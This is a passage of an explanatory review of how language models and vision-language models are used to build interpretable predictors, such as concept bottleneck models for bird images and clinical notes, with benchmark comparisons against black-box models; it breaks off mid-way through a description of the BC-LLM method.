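# Using large language models to build interpretable predictors: concept bottlenecks, additive models and rules

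## What these predictors are and why they are built

A predictor uses the known facts of a case to guess an unknown one. For example, it might use a discharge note to predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month, or a photograph to identify a bird's species. Some predictors are short enough to read, such as a risk score that adds a point for each of five conditions. Others, especially deep neural networks, are usually called black boxes because their computations are too large or tangled for a person to follow.

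Readable predictors have worked well on tables of data but poorly on images and text. Since 2022, researchers have tried to fix this with foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. These include language models and vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together and can score how well a phrase fits a picture. The plan is to have a foundation model turn the picture or document into a modest number of features with ordinary names ("striped chest", "patient lives alone"), then use a short formula to make the prediction from those features. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the largest family of predictors that use named features as an intermediate step. Its collection includes 2 papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

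The reasons for wanting a readable predictor are mostly practical. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) examines COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. The score also ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge could see that omission at once if the formula were written out. Rudin also rejects the common remedy of fitting a simpler model to imitate the black box and offering it as the explanation. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misrepresents the original in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

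### Tables, where readable models do well

Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate when the data are structured and the features are already meaningful. On such data, she says, logistic regression or a short list of rules often does about as well as a deep network or a large ensemble of trees. In her own project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models and then repairing the data brought significant gains. She sees reason to expect the same elsewhere, because finite data often allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and the larger that set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one.

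Later comparisons mostly support her view. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each column, with seven common alternatives on twenty tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, pooled 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently won, though neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows or columns. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an additive model called the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, against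 0.8439 for the boosted-tree system CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a neural network pretrained on tables. The additive model took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

The rankings look worse for readable models. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) hand-picked 51 of 1,053 tables and rated models on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten expected wins for each loss. In their first results, the best deep networks matched or beat boosted trees once tuned and combined into ensembles, and foundation models pretrained on tables dominated the small datasets. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on one such pretrained network, every method in the benchmark's top ten is now either a tabular foundation model or a heavily optimised automated system, which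 leaves no readable models among them.

But Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a model can rank low while losing most of its matches by only a thousandth, as in the cardiovascular data. Readable models probably lose a little accuracy on most tables, often too little to matter. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) report an additive model that ranked in the top third of some 30 methods on 300 tables. On 40 regression tables, its accuracy also fell less than that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree black box, when the test cases came from regions missing from the training data. However, the model has a term for every pair of columns, and it did less well without them. A table with 30 columns therefore produces 435 pair plots, which few people will read through.

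### Pixels and words are not readable columns

None of this applies to a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a row with about 150,000 columns, and no column means anything by itself, because the pixel that shows a beak in one picture may show sky in another. Keeping only the twenty most useful pixels wouldn't help. As Rudin puts it, "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". Word counts are easier to interpret than pixels, but they ignore context. A column that counts the word "smoking" has the same value for "no history of smoking" as for "still smoking".

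Neural networks get round the problem by computing an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image or text. A linear classifier trained directly on those numbers, known as a linear probe, can be accurate, and its formula is as simple as that of any risk score. But a reader can't interpret a weight of 0.8 on the 317th number of an embedding, because that number has no name.

Rudin argues that images don't require black boxes. She points to networks that compare patches of a picture with stored patches from training images, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, argues that interpretable models can solve even the hardest vision benchmarks. But these networks explain a label by resemblance ("this throat looks like that sparrow's throat") and don't provide a list of named features that a person could check and correct.

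### The parts of a concept bottleneck

A concept is a feature with a name in ordinary words. The part of the predictor that assigns each input a value for each concept is the concept extractor. The final, readable part that turns those values into a prediction is the transparent head. With c₁ to cₖ for the concept values, the usual heads are these:

- A sparse linear layer computes a score s = b + w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ, where b is a constant (the intercept) and most of the weights w are zero. For a yes/no outcome, the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score into a probability. If the weights are small whole numbers, the result is a scoring system of the kind doctors add up by hand.
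- An additive model replaces each weight with a curve: s = b + g₁(c₁) + … + gₖ(cₖ). A person can plot each curve and read it separately. When a concept takes only two values its curve has only two points, so with yes/no concepts the additive model is a linear one again.
- A small decision tree routes each case through a few tests to a leaf that holds the prediction.
- A rule set is a collection of if-then conditions. In the weighted version that Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, use, the score is b plus the weights of whichever rules match the case, and its sign decides the class.

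Rules can also form an ordered list. Rudin gives an example with three rules. It predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as COMPAS. An algorithm found the list by minimising the share of training cases misclassified plus λ times the number of rules. When λ is 0.01, each added rule must reduce training error by at least one percentage point.

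A concept bottleneck model feeds the output of a concept extractor into a transparent head, with no other intended path from input to output. Knab and colleagues state that this design assumes the input holds no further information about the label once the concept values are known. An incomplete list of concepts breaks that assumption. Accuracy then drops, or the concept values carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names convey, which is called leakage. The model is also interpretable only from the concept values onward. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the extractor as expressive but black-box. Without the extractor's power, these models could not compete on images.

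### Human labels and their cost

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and modern form. In 2009 two research groups had already built face and animal recognisers that based their predictions on human-chosen attributes, but ordinary neural networks later overtook them. Koh and colleagues took a standard network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match a human label for its concept. They write the prediction as f(g(x)), where g is the extractor and f is the head.

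They tested this on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 with the bottleneck and 0.441 without it. The second was identifying the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The standard network misclassified 17.5% of test images. The bottleneck misclassified 19.9% when they trained the extractor and head together, which lets the concept values shift towards whatever helps predict the label, and about 24% when they trained the two parts separately.

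The gain was that a person could correct a concept value and have the head recompute the prediction. Correcting two of the ten concepts on the x-rays cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's own labels, so the experiment only simulated a radiologist making them. The head for the x-rays was a small three-layer network, which is not transparent. Replacing it with a linear layer left accuracy before any correction similar but made corrections less helpful, and the authors could not explain why.

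Training needs human concept labels, which Koh and colleagues name as the drawback. For the birds, 112 attributes on 11,788 photographs make about 1.3 million values, and these were noisy enough that they replaced them with a majority vote for each species. For the knees, radiologists had to provide the labels. The knee model partly offset this by matching the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. But most applications have no such labels, and anyone who thinks of a new concept halfway through has to label every training image for it.

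### Three jobs for a foundation model

A foundation model can do up to three jobs in building such a predictor: propose the features, assign each input its feature values, and help fit the head. Knab and colleagues note that earlier work tended to conflate choosing concepts with detecting them in the data. The distinction matters here because the jobs differ in whether the foundation model is still needed when the finished predictor is applied to a new input.

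A developer uses the language model to propose features only once. The developer asks it which visible traits distinguish one species from another, gets a list of phrases, and perhaps removes the bad ones. Debole and colleagues found that some concepts in popular systems were irrelevant or not visible in an image. Once the list is finished, it is only text, and the language model can be switched off.

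Every new input needs a value for each concept. A vision-language model such as CLIP can supply this value by measuring the similarity between the embedding of an image and the embedding of a phrase. Developers can also ask other models directly whether the concept is present in an image, or ask a language model whether it is present in a document. If the head was trained on such values, the foundation model normally has to run again for each prediction. To avoid this, developers can train a smaller network to reproduce the foundation model's values, which saves computing, but the values still come from a black box. Alternatively, they can have a language model write the feature as code, such as a text pattern that finds a laboratory value in a note, so that no neural network is needed to evaluate it.

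A language model that helps fit the head is also not used after training ends. Kumar and colleagues have a language model write one rule at a time, while ordinary code scores each rule on the training data and sets its weight. Their finished classifier calls no language model. Fit-time use means using a foundation model to build a predictor but not to make its predictions.

### An invented example

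Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients who are likely to return within thirty days. All the numbers here are invented. The head is a linear layer over three yes/no concepts, with an intercept of −1.5:

| Concept | Weight | Value for this patient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient lives alone | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Admitted in the past six months | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Follow-up appointment booked | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

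The score is −1.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 0.5, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 62%. A nurse knows that the patient has just moved in with his daughter, so she changes the value of "lives alone" to 0. The score falls to −0.3 and the probability to about 43%. If the hospital flags everyone above 50%, her correction removes his flag. The nurse can also see from the weight of 0.8 that living alone multiplies the predicted odds of return by about 2.2, whatever a patient's other two values are.

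Many extractors return a degree instead of a yes or no. If the extractor returned 0.7 for "lives alone", the probability would be about 56%, but it is harder to interpret 0.7 than a yes or no. The sum also doesn't show how the extractor got its value from the note.

Many developers of concept bottlenecks think a foundation model can supply both the concepts and their values, because a person can still read and correct the values and every step after them. Others would use the model only during fitting, so that a formula or a piece of code handles each new case without a large network. Critics object that when the values come from a black box, a readable sum over them only moves the opacity into the features.

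## Image classifiers whose concepts come from a language model

The case for letting a foundation model supply both the concepts and their values is strongest for photographs. Koh and colleagues needed about 1.3 million human labels for their bird classifier, but within three years two groups had built bird classifiers of the same design without any concept labels. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues introduced a system called LaBo in *Language in a Bottle* (2022) and concluded that accuracy and interpretability in vision may be "less at odds than previously believed". In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues said their method could turn any neural network into a concept bottleneck "without labeled concept data, while retaining a high accuracy".

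The argument for these classifiers is roughly that people have already written down what most animals, foods and buildings look like, so a language model trained on that writing can produce the descriptions on request. A vision-language model then matches the descriptions to photographs. Developers still need photographs labelled by class, but nobody has to label concepts in them, such as whether a bird has a white chest.

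OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote LaBo's 500 sentences about each class in around five minutes, for about $0.20. At that price, describing all thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, would cost around $200.

### Writing and choosing the phrases

LaBo starts with five prompts per class, such as "describe what the black-throated sparrow looks like". The others cover appearance, colour, pattern and shape. GPT-3 answers in whole sentences, so a smaller language model, T5, cuts them into phrases. For example, "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". Yang and colleagues annotated 500 sentences by hand to train T5 to do this. A filter then deletes class names or replaces them with a general word such as "flower", because a concept called "orange dahlia" would only restate the class label. The prompts sometimes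 produce wrong descriptions. For ImageNet's class "mouse", which means the animal, GPT-3 described the computer device.

Many of the remaining phrases are no use. Yang and colleagues give two examples of what to avoid: "This is an animal", which is too general to separate one species from another, and the pair "Gills are bright pink" and "Pink gills", which repeat each other. For each class, LaBo therefore takes the full set S of candidate phrases and picks a subset C of fixed size that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

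F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c)

The first sum runs over the chosen phrases c in C. The second runs over all candidates s in S and uses each candidate's similarity φ to the closest chosen phrase.

D(c) measures how well a phrase discriminates between classes. LaBo averages the phrase's similarity to the training images of each class, rescales those averages into shares p that add up to one, and computes D(c) = Σ p log p, the negative of the entropy. With two classes, a phrase that fits both equally has shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and D = −0.69, while one with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 has D = −0.33. LaBo favors higher values, so a phrase that fits all the classes about equally, such as "This is an animal", scores poorly.

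The second sum measures coverage. Once "Gills are bright pink" is in the subset, adding "Pink gills" barely raises this sum, because every candidate that resembles "Pink gills" already has a close match in the subset. A phrase about the stem or the cap raises it more. At each step, the algorithm adds the phrase that increases F the most.

In the published settings, α is ten million or more, probably because CLIP gives a phrase fairly similar scores for every class, so D barely varies between phrases. β ranges from 0 to 100. It is 0 for ImageNet, so discrimination alone determined which phrases were chosen there. LaBo keeps ten phrases for each of the 200 bird species (2,000 in total) and fifty for each ImageNet class (50,000).

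Label-free CBM, the system that Oikarinen and colleagues built (CBM stands for concept bottleneck model), replaces this optimisation with simple filters. It asks GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising a class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. It then deletes any phrase that

- is longer than 30 characters,
- is too close in meaning to a class name,
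- nearly duplicates another phrase,
- doesn't score highly with CLIP on any training images, or
- proves too hard for the finished extractor to reproduce.

The filters leave 211 concepts for the birds and 4,505 for ImageNet. They are meant to help the reader and hardly affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 86.3% with all the filters and 86.6% with none.

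### Giving each photograph its values

LaBo takes its concept values from CLIP, which pairs an image encoder with a text encoder trained together on captioned images. Each value is the cosine similarity x·t / (|x||t|) between the image's embedding x and the phrase's embedding t. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a better match. LaBo does no further training at this step, so CLIP's errors carry over into the concept values.

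Label-free CBM uses CLIP's scores to train a concept layer on top of any image network, called the backbone. For each concept, the layer computes one weighted sum of the backbone's embedding. Training adjusts the weights until the sum for "a red head" rises and falls across the training photographs with CLIP's score for that phrase. To measure the match, Oikarinen and colleagues standardise both sets of scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every number, and take the cosine similarity. Cubing makes the clearest examples dominate, because a photograph three standard deviations above average counts as 27, while one that is one standard deviation above counts as 1. They drop any concept whose similarity stays below 0.45 on held-out photographs.

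A concept layer trained to match CLIP's scores also learns CLIP's mistakes, and CLIP returns a score for any phrase, even one that describes nothing visible. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found concepts such as "loud music" in Label-free CBM. Their system, *VLG-CBM*, takes its candidate phrases from the same GPT-3 prompts but checks them with Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around the part of a picture that matches a phrase and gives the box a confidence score. A training photograph is labelled 1 for a concept if the detector draws a box with confidence above 0.15, and 0 otherwise. Any phrase that never gets a box is dropped. The concept layer then learns to predict these labels from the backbone's embedding.

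The boxes make it more likely that a concept is something visible, although the detector produces a fair number of false positives. Another problem is that Srivastava and colleagues ask the detector only about the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for each photograph's own class. If "white chest" is on the list for one species but not another, a white-chested bird of the second species gets a 0 for that concept. The concept labels used for training therefore contain some information about the species beyond what is visible in the photograph.

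### From concept values to a class

LaBo gives every class a weight for every concept and predicts the class with the largest weighted sum. Before summing, it applies a softmax to the weights, which exponentiates them and divides by their total so that they are positive and add up to one. (They add up to one across concepts in the paper's text, but across classes in its formula.) Without the softmax, mean accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 85.7% to 81.3%. Positive weights are easy to interpret one by one, but no concept can count against a class, and each bird species' score is a sum of 2,000 terms.

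Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM use a sparse linear layer instead. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty. In Label-free CBM the penalty is

λ · (0.99 · Σ|w| + 0.005 · Σw²)

The absolute values push small weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ sets more of them to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues choose λ so that each class keeps between 25 and 35 concepts. Their ImageNet model connects "citrus fruit" strongly to both "orange" and "lemon". It distinguishes the two classes by using orange colours for "orange" and yellow colours and limes for "lemon".

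Srivastava and colleagues use an average of five concepts per class because a person can easily check five. They also tested whether listing the top five concepts of a larger model would work as well. Deleting all but the five largest weights for each bird species changed 81% of predictions in LaBo, 49% in Label-free CBM, and 0.12% in VLG-CBM. An explanation that lists five of LaBo's 2,000 concepts therefore leaves out most of what determines the predicted species.

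For a new photograph, LaBo runs CLIP's image encoder and compares the result with stored phrase embeddings. Label-free CBM runs the backbone, the concept layer and the sparse layer, and needs CLIP only if the developer chose CLIP's encoder as the backbone. VLG-CBM runs the same three parts and does not need the detector.

### One photograph of a bobolink

Srivastava and colleagues show the calculation VLG-CBM used to correctly identify a photograph of a bobolink, a North American songbird. The backbone, ResNet-18, is a fairly small image network already trained to tell the 200 species apart. It turns the pixels into an embedding of 512 numbers. For each phrase, the concept layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers. The system then subtracts the phrase's average over the training photographs and divides by its standard deviation, so a value of 0 for "small round body" means the photograph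 has an average score for that phrase. It then multiplies each value by the bobolink's weight for that phrase.

| Concept | Contribution to "bobolink" |
|---|---|
| Black V on the back | 4.30 |
| Black and white striped head | 1.94 |
| Black head and back | 0.27 |
| Small round body | 0.07 |
| No white stripes above the eyes | 0.01 |
| All other concepts | 0.03 |

The contributions add up to 6.62, and adding the bobolink's constant gives its score. The system does the same for the other 199 species and predicts the one with the highest score. The missing eye stripes raise the bobolink's score because a below-average value times a negative weight is positive. Other concepts contribute a small remainder because five concepts per species is an average, and some species use more.

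Two phrases supply 94% of the sum, so a birdwatcher who disagrees with the prediction can check those two first. She might also notice that a striped head and a black head are hard to reconcile. She can't tell from the table which of them the photograph shows, because each value is computed from 512 unnamed numbers.

### How close the accuracy comes

The reported accuracies look good. With all the training images, LaBo averaged 85.72% over eleven datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe on the same encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. The table gives each system's accuracy on the bird dataset and ImageNet, followed by the accuracy of its black-box comparison.

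| System | Encoder | Birds: system / black box | ImageNet: system / black box | Concepts per class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.9% / 84.5% | 84.0% / 83.9% | All of them |
| Label-free CBM | ResNet-18 (birds), ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 74.3% / 76.7% | 72.0% / 76.1% | 25 to 35 |
| VLG-CBM | ResNet-18 (birds), ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 75.8% / 76.7% | 73.2% / 76.1% | 5 on average |

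For VLG-CBM on ImageNet, the black-box figure is the one that Oikarinen and colleagues report for the same kind of network.

Accuracy depends mostly on the encoder, so figures from different encoders are not comparable and do not show that LaBo is the best method. VLG-CBM scores 75.8% on the birds with the ResNet-18 trained on those species and 60.4% with a small CLIP encoder. LaBo's accuracy of 81.9% also drops with a weaker encoder. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, list it at 66.8% among methods that use older convolutional networks, and they warn that differences between encoders limit direct comparison.

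Comparing each system with a black box on the same encoder is more informative. All three systems come within about three points of their black boxes on the birds, but the gaps are wider on other data. LaBo trailed by more than four points on photographs of textures and by almost four on satellite images. Label-free CBM lost about five points on both Places365, a collection of scenes such as mountains and kitchens, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs.

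The black boxes also have an advantage in these comparisons because they can use every number in the embedding. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted a second model directly to the embedding, with the same 25 to 35 weights per class as Label-free CBM. It was less accurate than Label-free CBM on CIFAR-100 (58.3% against 65.1%) and Places365 (38.5% against 43.7%), but about two points more accurate on both ImageNet and the birds. So if a developer wants a short formula, using named concepts as its inputs may not reduce accuracy.

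Label-free CBM with GPT-3's phrases scored about 15 points higher than post-hoc CBM, an earlier method that used the experts' own list of bird attributes and reached 59.6% on the same ResNet-18. This is perhaps the most striking comparison in favor of the view that foundation models can replace human labels.

I'd be more cautious about what high accuracy implies here.

The ResNet-18 had already learned to separate the 200 species before the concepts were added, and a concept layer with random weights on top of it also reached 68.9% accuracy with five concepts per class. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. GPT-3 sometimes omits an important concept, and the patterns that separate two species of snake may be too fine to put into words. Where CLIP is weak and human labels exist, as in much of medicine, the researchers recommend using the labels.

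### Descriptions in place of lists

All three systems fix their list of concepts before classifying a new photograph, and recent work has mostly criticized that list. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that concepts chosen in advance may predict the label poorly or be impossible to learn from the available data. They say such models often perform much worse than black-box models once researchers control for leakage.

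The mildest response is to make the concept list replaceable. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) keeps the GPT-3 prompts of Label-free CBM for its main experiments, and also tests how well the model handles concepts from the newer DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) instead remove CLIP. They converted more than 40 existing image classifiers into bottlenecks without concept labels, and derived the final linear layer without supervised training. They report higher accuracy than supervised bottlenecks that rely on CLIP.

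*AnyBottle* (2026) selects its concepts from a pool of features that an algorithm has found in the embeddings, so it doesn't need a language model to propose them. The algorithm can be, for example, a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an embedding as many features of which only a few are active at a time. A black-box classifier on the same backbone acts as a teacher. Each round adds the feature that best accounts for the bottleneck's errors on inputs where it disagrees with the teacher. The classifier can use the features in the order they were selected and stop early on an easy image. Across six image and two text datasets, it used fewer concepts than other annotation-free methods, and its performance stayed close to that of the black box. But features found this way start without names, and Cagliyan and colleagues point out that matching them to a vocabulary afterwards can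 give brittle or overly general names.

*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (ICLR 2026) presents another approach, LangCBM, in which a vision-language model writes a description of the visual concepts in each picture. A lightweight step then extracts the concepts from the text and classifies the picture. The developers train the model on example outputs and can add reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. They report competitive accuracy for both concepts and labels, and high accuracy after corrections to the concepts. A reader can dispute a written statement that a bird has a striped head more easily than a cosine similarity. However, LangCBM has to run a large generative model on every new photograph, whereas LaBo needs only an image encoder.

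Cagliyan and colleagues drop the concept layer. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, writes five captions for each photograph, and a program replaces any class or group name with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A text classifier then predicts the label from the captions alone. This method reached 76.9% on the birds and, with a larger captioning model, 73.9% on ImageNet. On 102 kinds of flower it reached 84.2%, compared with 96.6% for LaBo in the same comparison, probably because the captions leave out details that an embedding keeps.

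Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction because the classifier never has access to the pixels. That claim seems too strong, since a captioning model that can identify the species may still choose words that reveal it, even after the program has removed the name. The text classifier is also a neural network, RoBERTa, so its predictions don't come from a short formula. The researchers find out which phrases mattered by deleting them one at a time and measuring how far the score drops. This is the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Rudin objects to.

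Their phrases can still be used in a readable model. When Cagliyan and colleagues put them into VLG-CBM in place of GPT-3's list and kept everything else the same, accuracy on the bird images rose from 75.8% to 76.3%, with similarly small gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues had also found little difference on ImageNet, where LaBo scored 84.0% with GPT-3's phrases and 84.1% with sentences from Wikipedia. With plenty of training images, a language model seems to help mainly by saving people the work of writing the list.

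## Text and clinical classifiers that put questions to a language model

Documents suit this approach better than photographs, because the language model that proposes the concepts can also read the documents. Each concept becomes a question, such as "Does the note mention housing problems?", and the language model answers it for every note. A linear model then predicts the outcome from the answers.

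The language model can base its answer on the whole sentence rather than on word counts, and anyone reading the note can dispute the answer.

### Text Bottleneck Models

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 for both tasks in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. Each concept in their Text Bottleneck Models has a name, a description, a question, the permitted answers, a guide to when each answer applies, and a number for each answer. For "build quality" in product reviews, "positive" is +1, "negative" is −1, and "uncertain" and "not applicable" are both 0.

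The system starts with no concepts and goes through this loop 30 times:

1. It looks for training texts that the current concepts fail to separate. For each text, it finds the ten texts with the closest concept values and averages their prediction errors, then takes the 20 texts with the worst averages.
2. GPT-4 receives those texts with their labels, along with the existing concepts, and writes one new concept.
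3. A second prompt repairs ambiguous questions and formatting errors.
4. GPT-4 answers the new question for the training texts, and the system refits the linear head.
5. The system keeps the concept if the score on 100 random training texts improves by more than a set threshold.

In an example from Ludan and colleagues, the only concepts so far are "atmosphere" and "food quality". Two restaurant reviews score +1 on both, but one gives three stars and the other five. The three-star reviewer complains about a limited menu, so adding the concept "menu variety" can separate the two reviews.

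To answer a question, GPT-4 extracts the relevant passages, reasons about them and then picks an answer. For one review, it chose "wide variety" and quoted "food for everyone, with 4 generations to feed". The head is a linear regression for ratings and a logistic regression for class labels.

Ludan and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. It averaged 89.6% on three sentiment classification tasks, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4 with up to ten worked examples, and 82.5% for DeBERTa, a much smaller fine-tuned language model. It did less well on six tasks outside sentiment, averaging 74.5% against 82.3% for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The gap was widest for fake news (75.5% against 95.0%) and patents (46.4% against 60.4%).

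They argue this is because sentiment splits into parts that a person can judge separately and add up, but fake news doesn't. Whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum of separate answers can't express that. GPT-4's answers were also worse for fake news, matching human answers 55% of the time on the median concept, compared with 89% for restaurant reviews.

The bottleneck's win over DeBERTa probably has more to do with small training sets than with concepts. DeBERTa scored only 51% on a task with three possible answers, so 250 examples were too few for it. GPT-4 is a fairer comparison because it also supplies the concept values. On the same task, the bottleneck scored 86.4% and GPT-4 alone scored 86.8%.

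Three of the paper's authors examined the concepts for six datasets and judged about 25% redundant. Another common fault, found in about 15%, was that the concept gave away the label. In five runs on the same restaurant reviews, the mean squared error ranged from 0.29 to 0.48, and the two best runs both included concepts that gave away the label, such as "overall restaurant quality". If GPT-4 is in effect rating the restaurant, the linear head is only passing on that rating.

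A developer can at least see such a concept in the list and delete it. The list can also expose flaws in a dataset. On the three-answer task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the loop produced "hypothesis truthfulness", a concept that depends on only one of the two sentences. Earlier researchers had found that models could exploit this shortcut.

With only 50 training reviews, accuracy peaked at around five concepts and then fell as more were added. In one run, the selected concepts included "menu misrepresentation", which was too specific to help on new reviews. Step 5 does little to prevent this because it scores each concept on training texts.

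### A radiologist's questions

In medicine, a specialist may already know what to ask. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) lets experts write the questions and uses Flan-T5-XXL, an open language model, to answer them. A hospital can run Flan-T5 on a single graphics processor, so it doesn't have to send patient records elsewhere.

The concept value is the probability that Flan-T5 assigns to "yes", divided by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the value is 0.75. The system splits a long note into up to four pieces, computes a value for each, and keeps the highest, so one misleading passage can give the whole note a high value.

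McInerney and colleagues used public hospital records to predict readmission within 30 days and death in hospital, among other outcomes. They asked about the ten most common diagnosis codes and added two questions of their own: whether the patient has a chronic illness, and whether the condition is life-threatening. For chest x-ray reports, a radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" The linear model used the answers to predict 12 findings.

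The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | Readmission | Death in hospital | X-ray findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on Flan-T5's answers | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Linear model on the recorded diagnosis codes | 0.645 | 0.697 | – |
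| Linear model on 100 word frequencies | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
| Linear model on 30,000 word frequencies | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| Clinical BERT, a fine-tuned neural network | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
| Flan-T5 asked for the outcome directly | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

The questions did slightly better than a similar number of word frequencies, and clearly worse than 30,000 word frequencies. Some loss may be acceptable, because 30,000 weights are too many for a person to read. The x-ray comparison also favours the word-based models, because an automatic labeller had derived the 12 findings from the wording of the reports.

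The two extra hand-written questions raised the AUC for death from 0.752 to 0.806, but asking whether a condition is life-threatening is close to asking whether the patient will die. McInerney and colleagues warn against questions like "Is the patient at risk of death?", which predict well but leave unexplained how the language model reached its answer.

Replacing the probabilities with yes-or-no answers lowered the same figure to 0.719. The accuracy therefore depends partly on intermediate values such as 0.75.

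The radiologist also marked which of the 105 questions should support each finding. For 10 of the 12 findings, the model's weights ranked the marked questions above the others more often than expected by chance. In one case, the model predicted edema (fluid in the lungs) but the reference label was negative. The radiologist looked at the concept values, reread the report and concluded that the label was wrong.

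The model gave a dark area at the top of the lung a negative weight for lung collapse, although the sign should count towards it. Such an area suggests a pneumothorax, or air around the lung, which can cause part of the lung to collapse. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find a pneumothorax often don't report the less urgent collapse. If so, the weight reflects how radiologists write reports. The researchers consider the system far from ready for clinical use.

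### Searching over sets of questions

Both methods can end up with a poor list of questions. CHiLL depends on what the expert thought to ask, and a Text Bottleneck Model never removes a concept it has accepted. Many lists may also predict almost equally well. For example, "Does the patient smoke?" and "Has the patient ever smoked?" will often be about equally useful for prediction, and readers who see only one of them can't tell how arbitrary the choice was.

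*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) addresses both problems with a method called BC-LLM. The method keeps revising a small set of K questions, typically 4 to 10 in the experiments, and records how often each question appears in the sets it visits. A logistic regression makes the prediction from the answers.

The target is the posterior, which is the probability of each set c = (c₁, …, cₖ) given the data:

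p(c | y, X) ∝ p(c) · p(y | c, X)

X stands for the documents and y for their labels. The prior p(c) is how plausible the set was before anyone looked at the data. The second factor is the probability of the observed labels given that set, averaged over the possible weights of the logistic regression.

Nobody can calculate this for every set, because the number of possible questions is effectively infinite. BC-LLM instead samples sets using a standard technique called Metropolis-within-Gibbs. It proposes changing one question at a time and accepts or rejects each change by a rule designed so that, in the long run, each set is sampled in proportion to its posterior probability.

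The hard part is finding good new questions. A language model that has seen no data will suggest many irrelevant ones, and the sampler will spend most of its time rejecting them. If the language model sees all the data, its suggestions can be treated as draws from the posterior, but then the acceptance probability is always 1, so the sampler accepts even bad suggestions. Feng and colleagues instead use half the data to generate suggestions and the other half to test them.

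Before the search starts, the language model lists short phrases for each document, such as "chronic kidney disease". A regression on these phrases finds the most predictive ones, and the language model turns them into the first K questions. Each update then has five steps:

1. Drop one of the K questions.
2. Choose a random half of the data and fit a regression that predicts the label from the remaining questions and the phrases. List the phrases that add the most.
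3. Give that list to the language model, which writes about ten candidate questions and assigns each a probability.
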